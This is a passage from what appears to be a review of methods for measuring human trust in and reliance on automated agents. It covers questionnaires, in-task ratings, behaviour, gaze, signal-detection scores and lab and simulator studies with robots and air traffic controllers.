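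The controllers objected to rating their trust by degree. In a supplementary questionnaire, 78 percent agreed that they either trust automation or don't, and a trust level of 57 percent meant nothing to them. Their confidence did vary by degree, and they would use a tool they trusted if their confidence in it for the situation at hand was high enough. The disagreement with earlier research, which Kelly and colleagues consider a direct contradiction, may be mostly about words. The controllers used "trust" for something close to a yes-or-no decision to use the tool, and "confidence" for something like the graded expectation that researchers call trust. Controllers will probably give muddled answers to a questionnaire that uses "trust" for the graded quantity. They proposed plainer questions, including "Would you work live traffic with these tools?"

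When asked how often a tool could acceptably fail, the controllers answered never, once a year, or once in 100,000 interactions. Neville Moray, the psychologist who had re-analyzed the evidence on complacency, advised asking how many failures they had met in the past month, to learn whether their answers reflected experience or wishful thinking. The controllers also cared more about the kind of failure than the number, which a rating of overall reliability does not capture. They could forgive a tool that missed a complex conflict, but would stop trusting one that missed a single simple head-on conflict.

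The most serious gap is that Kelly and colleagues could not compare SATI scores with behaviour, such as how often controllers opened a tool. EUROCONTROL revised the questionnaire in 2007 to make it easier to use and improve its statistical properties. *Adapting a Human–Automation Trust Scale to an Air Traffic Management Environment* (2014) still found no validated trust scale that was suited to controllers and had been tested on them, and aimed to modify an existing one.

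### Ratings during the task

A questionnaire after a session makes people sum up an hour of changing trust in one answer, but researchers can instead collect short ratings during the work. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) tested such a rating with 28 people who directed simulated search-and-rescue drones. Software proposed flight paths, and every three minutes the researchers switched between good proposals and poor ones, some of which led through smoke or out of the search area. Participants kept a trust rating from 1 to 5 on the screen and pressed keys to raise, lower or confirm it.

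In the first three minutes of a mission, ratings averaged 2.98 with good proposals and 2.66 with poor ones, a difference in the expected direction but only about a third of a point. Participants often ignored the on-screen prompts until a researcher told them to respond, and those reminders may have added to their workload.

Researchers can summarise repeated trust ratings by the area under their curve over time, which is the sum of each rating multiplied by how long it lasted. Suppose a remote operator's trust in a crane is 4 out of 5 for half an hour and then, after several failed lifts, 2 for another half hour. The area is 4 × 30 + 2 × 30 = 180, which is an average of 3 over the 60 minutes. A single rating at the end would have been 2 and would not have reflected the earlier, higher trust.

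But an operator whose trust rose from 2 to 4 would have the same area under the curve. To judge calibration, one has to compare the curve with the crane's performance over the same hour. If rain degraded the crane's sensors in the second half, the first operator's trust fell along with the crane's performance, while the second operator's rose when it should have fallen.

### Behaviour

Trust ratings can't replace records of behaviour, because neither trust nor reliance directly reflects the other, as He, Demartini and Gadiraju note in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025). *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* describes a 1994 experiment in which information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Hartzler and colleagues also note that researchers record behaviour as it happens but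 usually hand out questionnaires later, when trust may have changed.

The simplest behavioural measure is whether someone turned a tool on. Kelly and colleagues call this crude, because a controller may trust a tool and still expect to do better without it, or may leave it open and ignore it. Acceptance and override rates are more informative, but they include cases where the person would have done the same anyway.

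Kelly and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly a controller responds to a displayed conflict and whether the instruction fits that conflict. Response time is hard to interpret by itself, because a fast response could come from a controller who follows the tool blindly or from one who had already spotted the conflict, and a slow response could be due to doubt or a busy radio frequency.

Checking is a closer measure of trust because people check when they aren't sure. Hartzler and colleagues treated accepting a proposal unread as a sign of high trust, reading it first as moderately low trust, and rejecting it unread as very low trust. Participants read 81 percent of the 841 sets of proposals, rejected 96 sets unread and accepted 23 unread. These choices were only modestly related to the latest trust rating. The evidence is also weaker than the reported statistics suggest, because the researchers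 were testing their own measure and treated 749 responses from 28 people as independent.

Hartzler and colleagues think participants checked so much because the workload was low. When people have little else to do, they will check even an agent they trust, so checking indicates trust best when it takes time away from other tasks.

When an operator supervises several machines, such as cranes, researchers can record how long each one runs before the operator checks it or intervenes. The average time is easy to calculate, but a long time may only mean that other machines needed help. The appropriate time also depends on how often the machine fails.

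### Gaze and bodily signals

An eye tracker records where a person looks, how often and for how long. The best support for using gaze as a sign of trust comes from Muir and Moray's 1996 experiments with a simulated industrial plant, which Kelly and colleagues cite. Operators looked at a subsystem less often the more reliable it was and the more they trusted it. Gaze might also reveal differences that controllers don't report as differences in trust. The controllers who called trust a yes-or-no matter also said that they monitor some colleagues, systems and pilots more closely than others. But an eye tracker can't show whether a controller who looked at an alert took it in.

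Bodily signals are harder to connect to trust. Heart rate and sweating rise with effort and stress from any cause, and controllers in heavy traffic experience a lot of both. Hartzler and colleagues used pupil size to estimate mental workload rather than trust. They describe physiological measures of trust as exploratory and say researchers seldom use them because the equipment is expensive and obtrusive.

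*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) includes two kinds of brain recording in a set of measures for people who supervise autonomous ships from shore. EEG records electrical activity, and fNIRS uses light to track blood oxygen. The paper combines these with questionnaires and behaviour, which seems sensible because there is no accepted way to convert a brain signal or a heart rate into a level of trust.

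### Sound and unsound outputs

None of these records shows whether someone relied on the agent in the right cases. Measuring that requires sorting decisions by whether the agent's output was sound. In a hypothetical example, a planning agent in a yard proposes 200 container moves, of which 160 are sound, and supervisors A and B each review all 200.

| | Supervisor accepts | Supervisor rejects |
|---|---|---|
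| **Sound move (160)** | Correct: A 128, B 152 | Underreliance: A 32, B 8 |
| **Unsound move (40)** | Overreliance: A 32, B 8 | Correct: A 8, B 32 |

Both supervisors accept 160 moves, or 80 percent, which matches the agent's accuracy. But A makes 64 errors, while B makes 16. A accepts 80 percent of both the sound and the unsound moves, as one would expect if A chose at random. A would have made only 40 errors by accepting every move.

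A score called d′ ("d-prime") puts a number on this difference. It comes from signal detection theory, which describes how well people pick out a signal from noise. The formula is

d′ = z(share of sound moves accepted) − z(share of unsound moves accepted),

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50 percent has a z of 0, 80 percent has 0.84, 95 percent has 1.64 and 20 percent has −0.84. A's d′ is therefore 0.84 − 0.84 = 0, meaning no discrimination at all. B accepts 95 percent of the sound moves and 20 percent of the unsound ones, so B's d′ is 1.64 + 0.84, or about 2.5.

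d′ keeps discrimination apart from a general willingness to accept. Suppose supervisor C accepts 128 sound moves and only 2 unsound ones. C's d′ is also about 2.5, but C is more cautious than B and makes 34 errors, nearly all of them sound moves turned away. If accepting an unsound move does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, C's decisions do less harm than B's. Two people with the same d′ can therefore differ a lot in how appropriate their reliance is, because d′ takes no account of what each error costs.

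### Comparing the decision with the person's own judgement

The two-by-two table leaves out what the supervisors would have done without the agent. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two scores that account for this. To measure them, a person first decides alone, then sees the agent's advice and makes a final decision.

- **Relative AI reliance** covers the cases where the person was wrong at first and the agent was right. It is the share of these in which the person switches to the right answer.
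- **Relative self-reliance** covers the cases where the person was right at first and the agent was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person keeps the right answer.

Both scores are 1 for someone who always picks the better answer. To apply them to supervisor B, suppose that each container has exactly one right slot, that B writes down a slot before seeing the agent's proposal, and that B uses their own slot after rejecting a proposal.

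| B's first choice | Agent's proposal | Containers | B accepts the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 120 | 120 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong (a different slot) | 10 | 2 |

B's relative AI reliance is 32/40 and relative self-reliance is 24/30, both equal to 0.8. Of the 152 sound proposals that B accepts, 120 match the slot B had already chosen. B puts 176 containers in the right slot, compared with 150 for B alone and 160 for the agent alone. For 8 containers, B correctly rejects the agent's slot but then uses another wrong one, so a correct rejection doesn't guarantee a correct placement.

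The same table is enough to calculate the reliance loss and discrimination loss that Guo and colleagues define. Their baseline is the score of the better of two fixed policies, always following the agent or always following the person, which here is 160 containers. Their benchmark is the score of a rational decision-maker who picks between B's choice and the agent's each time, which here is at most 190. Combining B's judgement with the agent's can therefore add at most 30 containers to the baseline.

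They then ask how well a rational decision-maker could do while siding with the agent exactly as often as B does. B and the agent disagree on 80 containers, and B sides with the agent on 40 of them. A rational decision-maker with the same quota would choose the 40 cases where only the agent is right, and would reach 190. The two losses are

reliance loss = (190 − 190) / 30 = 0

discrimination loss = (190 − 176) / 30 = 0.47.

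B follows the agent often enough but sometimes in the wrong cases. A supervisor who always followed the agent would place 160 containers correctly. That is the best possible result at that level of reliance, so this supervisor would have no discrimination loss but would have a reliance loss of 1.

The benchmark is the weak point of this method. Reaching 190 requires knowing who is right in every disagreement, and the display may not show enough information for that. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that when every case is different, a benchmark calculated from known outcomes is too high, because it gives the rational decision-maker the benefit of hindsight. They also calculate a lower estimate by grouping similar cases. A lower benchmark would also shrink B's discrimination loss.

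The losses also mean little when combining person and agent can barely improve performance. Guo and colleagues re-analyzed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews in which the AI outperformed people so consistently that the benchmark was barely above the baseline. Because the losses are divided by this difference, a few errors can produce a very large loss.

Schemmer's scores and Guo's losses both require the person's own first judgement, and asking for it changes the work. A controller who must choose a solution before seeing the tool's advice will probably think harder about the conflict than one who sees the advice straight away. In a busy sector, the controller may not have time to choose one first.

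### Rare failures

All these scores depend on how people respond when the agent is wrong, and a good agent is rarely wrong. Even with 40 unsound moves, as in the yard example, the estimates are imprecise. B accepted 20 percent of them, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 10 to 35 percent. The uncertainty in that rate alone gives B's d′ a range of about 2.0 to 2.9.

If the agent were right 99 percent of the time, only 2 of the 200 moves would be unsound. If B still accepted about 95 percent of the sound moves, B's d′ would be about 2.6 after rejecting both unsound moves, 1.6 after rejecting one and 0.7 after rejecting neither. A single decision could therefore make B look either excellent or mediocre. (The d′ figures use a standard correction that adds half a case to each count, because z is infinite at 0 and 100 percent.)

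An operator would have to catch 29 failures in a row to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they catch at least 90 percent of failures. If the agent fails once in 1,000 proposals and makes 200 proposals a shift, observing 29 failures would take about 145 shifts. At one failure in 100,000 interactions, the rate some controllers called acceptable, it would take 2.9 million interactions. Measuring relative self-reliance takes even more data, because it counts only the failures where the person's initial decision was right.

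Researchers get around this in simulation by seeding errors, or planting unsound outputs among the sound ones. They then know which outputs are wrong, can include enough of them for a useful score, and can give every participant the same ones. But the planted errors need to resemble the agent's real ones. Someone who rejects a fairly obvious error, such as a flight path through a marked smoke zone, may still accept a heading that is wrong by only a few degrees.

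Seeding many errors also changes the behaviour that researchers want to measure. Someone who sees bad proposals every few minutes learns to expect them and will probably check more than someone who hasn't seen one for months. The order of good and bad proposals also matters. In the drone experiment by Hartzler and colleagues, people who saw poor proposals at the start of a mission later rejected more of the good ones.

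To study a rare failure, researchers can let the agent work well for a long time and then plant a single error. Each participant supplies only one useful observation, because a second error would no longer be a surprise. If 9 of 30 people miss the error, the miss rate is 30 percent, with a confidence interval from about 17 to 48 percent. Researchers can use this to roughly estimate the group's miss rate, but they learn almost nothing about any one person.

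### Live operations and simulation

Control rooms and terminals can log acceptances, overrides and response times during normal work. Judging whether each output was sound takes more effort. An analyst can replay a traffic recording and estimate whether two aircraft would have come too close if the controller had not ordered a turn. In a yard, an inspector can often see that an accepted move left a container in the wrong place, but has to guess how a rejected move would have turned out. Analysts can calculate acceptance rates from the logs alone, but they need these judgements to fill in the two-by-two table and calculate d′.

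Staff can fill in questionnaires after a shift, but they may have reasons not to answer frankly. One controller told Kelly and colleagues that after an accident a judge would ask why controllers had relied on a tool they didn't trust. Anyone who worries about this has a motive to report trust in every tool they use. Asking staff to rate their trust every 30 seconds is unsuitable during live traffic because it takes their attention from the aircraft. Eye trackers are less disruptive once in place, but staff may object to an employer recording where they look.

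An operator's own first judgement is also difficult to collect in live work. A partial solution is to run the agent without showing anyone its proposals while people work as usual, then compare those proposals with people's decisions. This shows where the two disagree and which was right, so it is enough to calculate Guo's baseline and estimate the benchmark. It doesn't show what people would have done after seeing the advice, so it isn't enough to calculate either of Schemmer's scores.

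In air traffic control, seeded errors should be used only in simulation, because even a false proposal that the controller rejects takes time away from real aircraft. A yard might be able to plant a bad move in its planning software and block it before any machine acts on it. Airports already test baggage screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray pictures.

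People may not behave the same way in a simulator as at work. Kelly and colleagues caution that controllers may accept tools in simulation that they wouldn't rely on with lives at stake, though they also note that Moray found no difference in how British military controllers worked with simulated and real aircraft. Controllers in a simulation may also use a new tool for only a few days or weeks, so their scores are those of beginners, while controllers in an operations room would have years of experience with it.

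## Laboratory experiments with robots and volunteers

In a laboratory, researchers can decide when an agent fails and who sees it, so they can find out how the failure affects trust. The participants are often volunteers who have never done the job, and many first encounter the agent on the day of the experiment.

### Trust, self-confidence and manual control

Lee and Moray's simulated pasteurization plant had three automatic controllers, and operators could use them or run the plant by hand. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments with such a plant. In the first, both brief and continuous faults affected trust over several trials. In the second, Lee compared operators' use of the controllers with their trust in them and their confidence in their manual control. A statistical model that combined the two ratings with each operator's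 personal leaning accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 percent of the variation in use. The same pattern appeared in the third experiment, which used different faults.

Those percentages are high partly because time-series models like this one usually also predict each value from earlier ones, and someone who ran a pump by hand in the last trial will probably do so again. The personal leanings also matched operators' general attitudes to automation. The figures therefore don't measure how much trust contributes by itself.

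Pak, Rovira and colleagues (2016), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, cite Lee and Moray's 1994 paper for the claim that people often don't use automation when their confidence in doing the task themselves exceeds their trust in the machine. Operators who overrate their skill will therefore take over too often, and better information about the machine won't correct that.

In Lee's fourth experiment, operators monitored automation more often when they didn't trust it, which agrees with Muir and Moray's gaze measurements. Because the researchers controlled the faults, they could show that faults changed trust. But they only measured trust, so its link to manual control is weaker evidence that trust affected manual control. A bad trial could have lowered trust and separately led operators to take over.

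### Following a robot that has already erred

The best-known experiment on overtrust in robots is by Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. Participants first worked with a robot on a non-emergency task to see how it behaved. Then fire alarms sounded, artificial smoke appeared, and they had to choose whether to follow the robot's instructions. They followed it even after seeing it make mistakes.

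Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, still interprets their work as evidence of overtrust. His talk abstract, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (2024), states that people tend to rely on robots when they shouldn't.

Participants may have followed the robot for other reasons. They knew they were in a study about a robot, so some may have doubted that the fire was real or assumed that the researchers wanted them to follow. Others may have thought that a robot could be bad at an everyday task and still know where the exits were. Whether following the robot was sensible also depends on what else they could have done. A guide who is right six times in ten is worth following for someone whose own guess would be right half the time, but not for someone who clearly remembers the door they came in by.

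In other experiments, failures did reduce trust. In *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette and Wagner (2015) varied how well a robot guided people in a navigation task, and a single failure significantly lowered trust in the next round. People in the smoke may also have trusted the robot less than before and followed it because they had no better idea. The smoke experiment is good evidence that people will follow a robot after seeing it err, but much weaker evidence about why. In the announcement from the Georgia Tech Research Institute, the researchers said, "We don't know why people trust or don't trust machines."

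People may also trust a robot for reasons unrelated to its skill. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), participants first searched an outdoor area with a robot, taking turns examining cubes for the key to a code. They then solved reasoning puzzles, waiting for the robot's recommendation on each one before answering. According to the paper's title, people trust a robot that pays attention to them even if it is wrong. Participants never learned whether the robot's answers were correct, so they could correct that trust only through their own reasoning. Yard supervisors could be in a similar position if they rarely learn how the moves they accepted turned out.

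### When the failure comes

In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) tested people with a robot whose reliability dropped temporarily at different points in the run. The operators could switch between autonomy modes. The drops affected their trust, when and how often they switched modes, and how well they thought they had performed. But participants' trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance. This is a problem for calibrating trust wherever people and robots share control. If a remote operator nudges a crane during an automatic lift and the container lands badly, the operator may find it hard to tell whether the nudge or the automation caused the error.

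A year later, Desai's group began to measure trust during the run. *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) argues that a rating taken after a run can give too much weight to its beginning and end. Such a rating is also a poor way to detect inertia, a tendency for trust to lag behind changes in the robot's performance. If trust has inertia, an operator might keep relying on a crane for several lifts after its sensors begin to fail, and then keep doubting it after a mechanic has fixed them.

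A report on the same research project, on the grants website Grantome, describes two further findings. Feedback about the robot's status can increase trust, but it also adds to the operator's workload. Operators also trusted the robot more when the researchers reduced their situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was going on around the robot. This is a good reason not to treat higher trust as a success, because people can become more trusting when they know less about the situation.

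### Several agents

De Visser, Momen and colleagues describe an experiment with four drones in which one faulty drone lowered trust in the three that worked properly. *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust* (2023) distinguishes trust in one member of a team (component-level trust) from trust in the whole team (system-wide trust). Its working hypothesis is that the weakest component limits system-wide trust.

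The hypothesis is reasonable when a job needs every machine. Suppose a container passes through a quay crane, a tractor and a stacking crane that finish 99, 99 and 80 percent of their jobs without help. If their failures are independent, about 78 percent of containers get through the chain without help. A supervisor should therefore have limited trust in the chain but trust the quay crane almost completely. According to the paper, when an action needs only some members of the team, only trust in those members has to be high enough.

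People seem to form trust both in individual robots and in the robots as a group. In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024), participants worked with a blue robot that moved in line with them and a red robot that operated farther away. They tended to prefer working with the blue robot but also saw the two, to some extent, as a single system. The paper suggests that proximity may have influenced trust. A robot's distance from a person is a poor guide to its ability, so this preference could leave trust poorly calibrated.

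In *"Good Enough" Agents*, Rodriguez (2023) had 104 online workers play a pursuit game in which each person and two software agents tried to catch a moving target. Participants played 20 rounds of 30 seconds. For half of them, both agents were off course about 10 percent of the time, and for the other half about 75 percent of the time. Because the two agents in a game always had the same reliability, the experiment doesn't test whether a faulty agent lowers trust in a sound one.

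Participants' trust ratings didn't differ significantly between the two groups or change significantly over the session. The teams with the less reliable agents performed better, averaging 3.87 captures per round compared with 3.5, so the similar ratings aren't necessarily a serious failure of calibration. One agent normally chased the target around the edge of the arena. With random errors in its steering, its captures rose from 0.85 a round to about 1.25. Rodriguez thinks the errors made it cover more ground and behave more like the other agent, which headed for where the target was going.

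The statistical test treated all 2,080 rounds as independent even though each person played 20, so the evidence for better performance is weaker than it appears. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can depart from its program more often without doing its job worse. A yard that counts how often a vehicle leaves its planned route could likewise misjudge its trustworthiness if some of the detours save time. The trust questions were about "my team" as a whole, so they couldn't show whether participants trusted one agent more than the other.

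### Confidence displays and prompts

In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter tested a display that updated a system's confidence as conditions changed, to help pilots judge individual cases. They compared it with a display of the system's overall reliability. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, report that the updating display improved trust calibration.

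Such a display could also improve discrimination between sound and unsound proposals. In a hypothetical example, 80 of an agent's 100 proposals are sound. The agent shows high confidence for 60, of which 57 are sound, and low confidence for 40, of which 23 are sound. Someone who accepts only the high-confidence proposals accepts 71 percent of the sound ones and 15 percent of the unsound ones, for a d′ of about 1.6. Someone who knows only that the agent is right 80 percent of the time would need another way to tell the proposals apart.

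The benefit depends on what the confidence figure measures. According to Cancro and colleagues, McGuirl and Sarter's figure measured how closely the current case matched the cases on which the system had been trained. That differs from the probability of being right, because a familiar kind of case can still be hard. The two figures are useful together because, as Cancro and colleagues point out, the operator should ignore even a high estimate of success if the current case is unlike anything in the training data.

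People also have to notice the display. Fukuchi and Yamada describe a 2020 experiment by Okamura and Yamada in which participants kept relying too much on an agent even though a reliability indicator was always on the screen. Extra signals helped correct this. The 2020 method triggers a signal when a person's past choices between relying on the agent and doing the task themselves suggest overreliance or underreliance. Correcting general overreliance is useful, but it doesn't by itself show that people became better at judging individual cases.

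Fukuchi and Yamada tried to predict when showing people an AI's confidence would help. Online workers saw 60 images of distorted characters and chose whether to type each one themselves or let an AI do it. The AI was right about half the time and did much better on some styles of image than others. Before each choice, a program predicted how likely the person was to choose the AI, both with and without seeing its confidence, and compared each prediction with the AI's chance of being right. In one case, the AI had an 85.4 percent chance of being right. The program predicted a 65.7 percent chance that the person would choose the AI if they saw the confidence figure, and a 34.9 percent chance if they didn't. Showing the figure would shrink the gap from 50.5 points to 19.7, so the program showed it.

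With this method, the 52 participants made about equally good choices whether they saw many cues or few. In an earlier group of 151 people who saw cues at random times, choices got worse as the number of cues fell. The score measured discrimination, meaning how well people's choices matched the AI's successes and failures. Preserving discrimination with fewer interruptions could be valuable in a control room where every message competes for attention. But the researchers collected data from the two groups separately, so other differences between them could have contributed to the result.

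The program's target is also questionable. The program is designed to match the probability that someone chooses the AI to the probability that the AI is right. Participants were right on 84.4 percent of the images they typed themselves. If the AI has a 60 percent chance of being right about an image and the person has an 84 percent chance, the person should type it every time, but the target is for them to choose the AI 60 percent of the time. Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that their method ignores the person's own ability.

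Many participants worked out for themselves where the AI was strong. Of the 45 who left comments, 21 said they had based their choices on visual features such as a blue background, and most of those 21 had identified real differences between the types of image. Crane operators could probably learn similar distinctions between types of container if they see enough lifts of each type and find out how each lift ended.

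### Explanations

An explanation can help people tell sound proposals from unsound ones if it reveals a flaw in the unsound ones. For example, a supervisor who sees that a routing agent chose a slot because it is close to gate 3 can reject the slot if gate 3 is closed. If the explanations for unsound proposals are as convincing as those for sound ones, people will accept more of both.

Experiments have found that explanations can increase reliance on a robot. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, put people in a simulated emergency where a guide robot directed them one way and a crowd of animated figures went another. People were more likely to follow the robot when it gave explanations. In a real emergency, this would save lives or lead to more deaths depending on whether the robot or the crowd was right.

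Rodriguez ran two larger studies of systems that recommend options, with 526 and 529 participants. Explanations and user controls, which designers often add to increase trust, could lead to overtrust. People overtrusted less when the recommendations were poorer, because they used their own judgement more. This suggests that people may rely on a good explanation instead of checking the recommendation. However, Cancro and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which a confidence figure changed trust but an explanation did not seem to.

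None of these results shows that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. Researchers have also tested explanation displays on professional controllers, who should be better than volunteers at spotting a bad reason.

### Apologies, promises and changes of authority

Trust repair is an attempt to restore trust after an error. Kox (2025), in *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, defines a trust violation as any behaviour by an agent that decreases a person's trust in it. An agent can therefore violate trust without making an error, and the fall in trust may be entirely justified. Kox says the aim is not to maximise trust. But many repair experiments measure whether trust rises again, and a rise is a good result only if trust had fallen too far.

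Suppose an operator accepts 90 percent of a machine's sound proposals and 30 percent of its unsound ones. After an apology, the rates rise to 96 and 48 percent. The operator's ability to tell sound proposals from unsound ones hasn't changed (d′ is about 1.8 in both cases), but the operator now accepts many more errors. This could still be an improvement if needless rejections did enough harm.

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), participants worked with a robot on tasks involving bricks and blocks, making this one of the experiments closer to yard work. The robot first succeeded and displayed a glad face, then failed and showed a sad face with a scripted apology and a request for a second chance. Participants rated their trust after each step on a 14-item scale. Success raised trust, failure reduced it sharply, and the apology only partly restored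 people's belief that the robot was reliable. Since the apology always followed the failure, some of the recovery might have happened without it.

Partial recovery of trust may be about right, because an apology is little evidence that a robot will do better next time unless something about the robot has changed.

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) studies both what people do and how they feel after a robot makes an error. On each trial, participants choose whether to let a robot deliver medicine by itself or steer it remotely, and they also have to count medicines. Each autonomous delivery has a 75 percent chance of success. After a failure, the robot gives a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial. The experiment can show how these messages change people's willingness to let the robot work alone. But because the chance of success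 is the same on every trial, people can't learn which deliveries will fail, so the experiment can't test discrimination.

Experiments have produced mixed results on where a robot should place the blame. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation task in which Bai and Chen had a robot depart from a person's instructions. Trust recovered most when the robot blamed external factors and least when it blamed its own integrity. But *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites experiments in which an apology that accepted responsibility worked better than a denial, and a denial was sometimes worse than no attempt to repair trust. These findings could both be true, since blaming the wind for a failed lift is different from denying that the lift failed.

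The truth of the explanation matters most for calibration. If a gust caused the failure, the operator has little reason to trust the crane less in still air. If the cause was a software fault, the same explanation would encourage operators to rely on a machine that is likely to fail again. In an experiment that measures only how much trust returns, the true and false explanations would appear equally successful.

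Timing and repetition also affect trust repair. *When Robots Say No* reports that in one simulated emergency, fewer people followed a robot out of a building when the repair came after the violation than during it. *WSM-Aware HRI* reports that apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as violations accumulate, and that breaking a promise reduces trust more sharply than failing again after a simpler repair. Participants seem to have judged the robot increasingly by what it did, as calibrated trust requires.

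A more substantial response to an error is to reduce what the agent may do without permission. *Put Words into Action* (Kroon, 2025) tested this in a simulated search-and-rescue mission with 30 participants. Each participant led two agents, one that moved freely and one that the participant controlled directly. About a third of the way through, the free agent started to act without approval. It then promised to do better, and for one group it also lowered its level of automation and let the participant restrict its cooperation with the other agent. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

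With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference, roughly one standard deviation. A change of authority could also be worthwhile without affecting trust. For example, if a yard requires a driverless tractor to get a person's approval before it enters a shared lane, that person has a chance to stop its next error even if the operators' trust in it stays the same.

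Kim, Cha and Jo (2026) plan to test how a warehouse robot can repair trust after an error. In *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*, they describe an online experiment in which people will work with a simulated robot that makes a minor or severe error and then gives a generic or humorous apology. They expect humour to help more after minor errors, and to lose its advantage or even backfire after severe ones. Their measures include trust and willingness to use the robot again, so the experiment should show what raises trust, but not what helps people catch the next error.

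### Untrained volunteers and frequent failures

Random assignment is the main strength of laboratory experiments. When researchers randomly choose which volunteers hear a robot apologize, a large difference between the groups is probably due to the apology. Records from a working terminal rarely support such a clear conclusion, because operators who trust their cranes less may also have older cranes or worse shifts.

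The agents in these experiments fail far more often than anyone would tolerate in a control room. The delivery robot fails a quarter of the time and the character-reading AI half the time. Like seeded errors in a simulator, such frequent failures probably keep participants alert, so the experiments may underestimate how often people would miss a failure after months without one.

The sessions are also short. Rodriguez's participants spent about ten minutes with their agents, which may be one reason their trust didn't change. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies published between 2007 and 2024 and found that long-term team growth has been studied far too little. A controller who uses a system for years could develop habits that a one-hour experiment wouldn't reveal.

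Real danger is even harder to reproduce. Morales, Carter and colleagues note in *Interaction Needs and Opportunities for Failing Robots* that little is known about how people react when a robot damages property or hurts someone. Artificial smoke can make participants hurry, but following the wrong robot does not put them in danger.

Lee and Moray's finding on self-confidence seems likely to apply to professionals, because they also have to weigh the machine's ability against their own. Their confidence will often be better founded than a volunteer's, so a preference for manual control that would be an error in the laboratory could be a sound decision at work. The results on apologies are less likely to apply to them, because a controller or crane operator can ask a technician what went wrong and usually has colleagues who have seen the same fault before.

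## Simulator studies with professional controllers

Professional controllers are experienced at detecting conflicts and have their own ways of solving them. They may reject a machine's advice because they have a better solution, and when they miss a conflict that a tool failed to flag, inexperience is unlikely to be the reason. Simulators let researchers study both situations without endangering anyone.

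### How a traffic simulation works

A traffic simulation runs from a script that gives each aircraft an entry time, route, speed and level. Software moves the aircraft across a radar display using a model of how they fly. The controller either sends instructions by datalink, a digital message link, or gives them by radio to a person playing the pilot, who types them in. What the controller does changes how the traffic develops. The software logs the instructions and the aircraft's positions, so researchers can later work out how close two aircraft came and when the controller acted.

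A high-fidelity simulation reproduces most of what a controller deals with at work, including the radio, the equipment and the planner at the next desk. Experiments on advice tools often leave some of this out to keep conditions comparable. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes an experiment in which all aircraft flew at the same level in still air, with traffic running at four times normal speed. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues used what they call a medium-fidelity simulator, with a display like the one at EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre. Controllers could change aircraft levels, but traffic ran at double speed and nobody used a radio. These simplifications can distort reliance in either direction, because controllers have more time to check a proposal when they have no radio calls to answer and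 less time when traffic moves faster.

Because good tools rarely fail, researchers stage failures by scripting a conflict and suppressing the tool's alert. They also need to know how often controllers detect similar conflicts without the tool, since professionals miss some of those too.

Planting a conflict is hard because a controller may turn one of the two aircraft early for some other reason, and then the conflict never happens. Westin's team had to adjust their scenarios repeatedly to keep controllers from solving the conflict too soon and other traffic from disrupting it. Controllers may also recognise traffic they have seen before, so the team rotated each scenario and renamed its entry and exit points, which gave them four versions with identical geometry.

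### When the aid misses a conflict

*Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) reports two experiments in which experienced controllers used a conflict detection aid. The simulated airspace followed the Free Flight concept, in which pilots share decisions that controllers normally make. When the aid was reliable, it improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. When it was inaccurate, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than they were without it.

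These controllers were able to find such a conflict, so the aid probably made them search less. That would fit *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review that finds complacency when manual tasks compete with an automated one for people's attention. Controllers are in that position for most of a busy shift.

Doing worse when the aid fails does not by itself show overtrust, as Moray argued about monitoring in general. Suppose controllers catch 90 of 100 conflicts by hand. An aid announces 95 of the 100, and because the controllers now search less, they find only 60 percent of the 5 it misses. They catch 98 in total, so the aid helps even though they do worse than by hand on the conflicts it misses. They would be better off without it only if it announced fewer than 75 of the 100, because 75 + 0.6 × 25 = 90. (This assumes that they act on every alert and that false alarms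 cost nothing.)

The result matters more for anyone relying on the controller as a backup. An engineer who tested the aid and the controllers separately might multiply their miss rates, 5 percent and 10 percent, and expect 1 conflict in 200 to get past both. In this example the controllers miss 40 percent of the conflicts that the aid misses, so the true figure is 1 in 50. Estimating the safety of the combination requires testing controllers while they use the aid.

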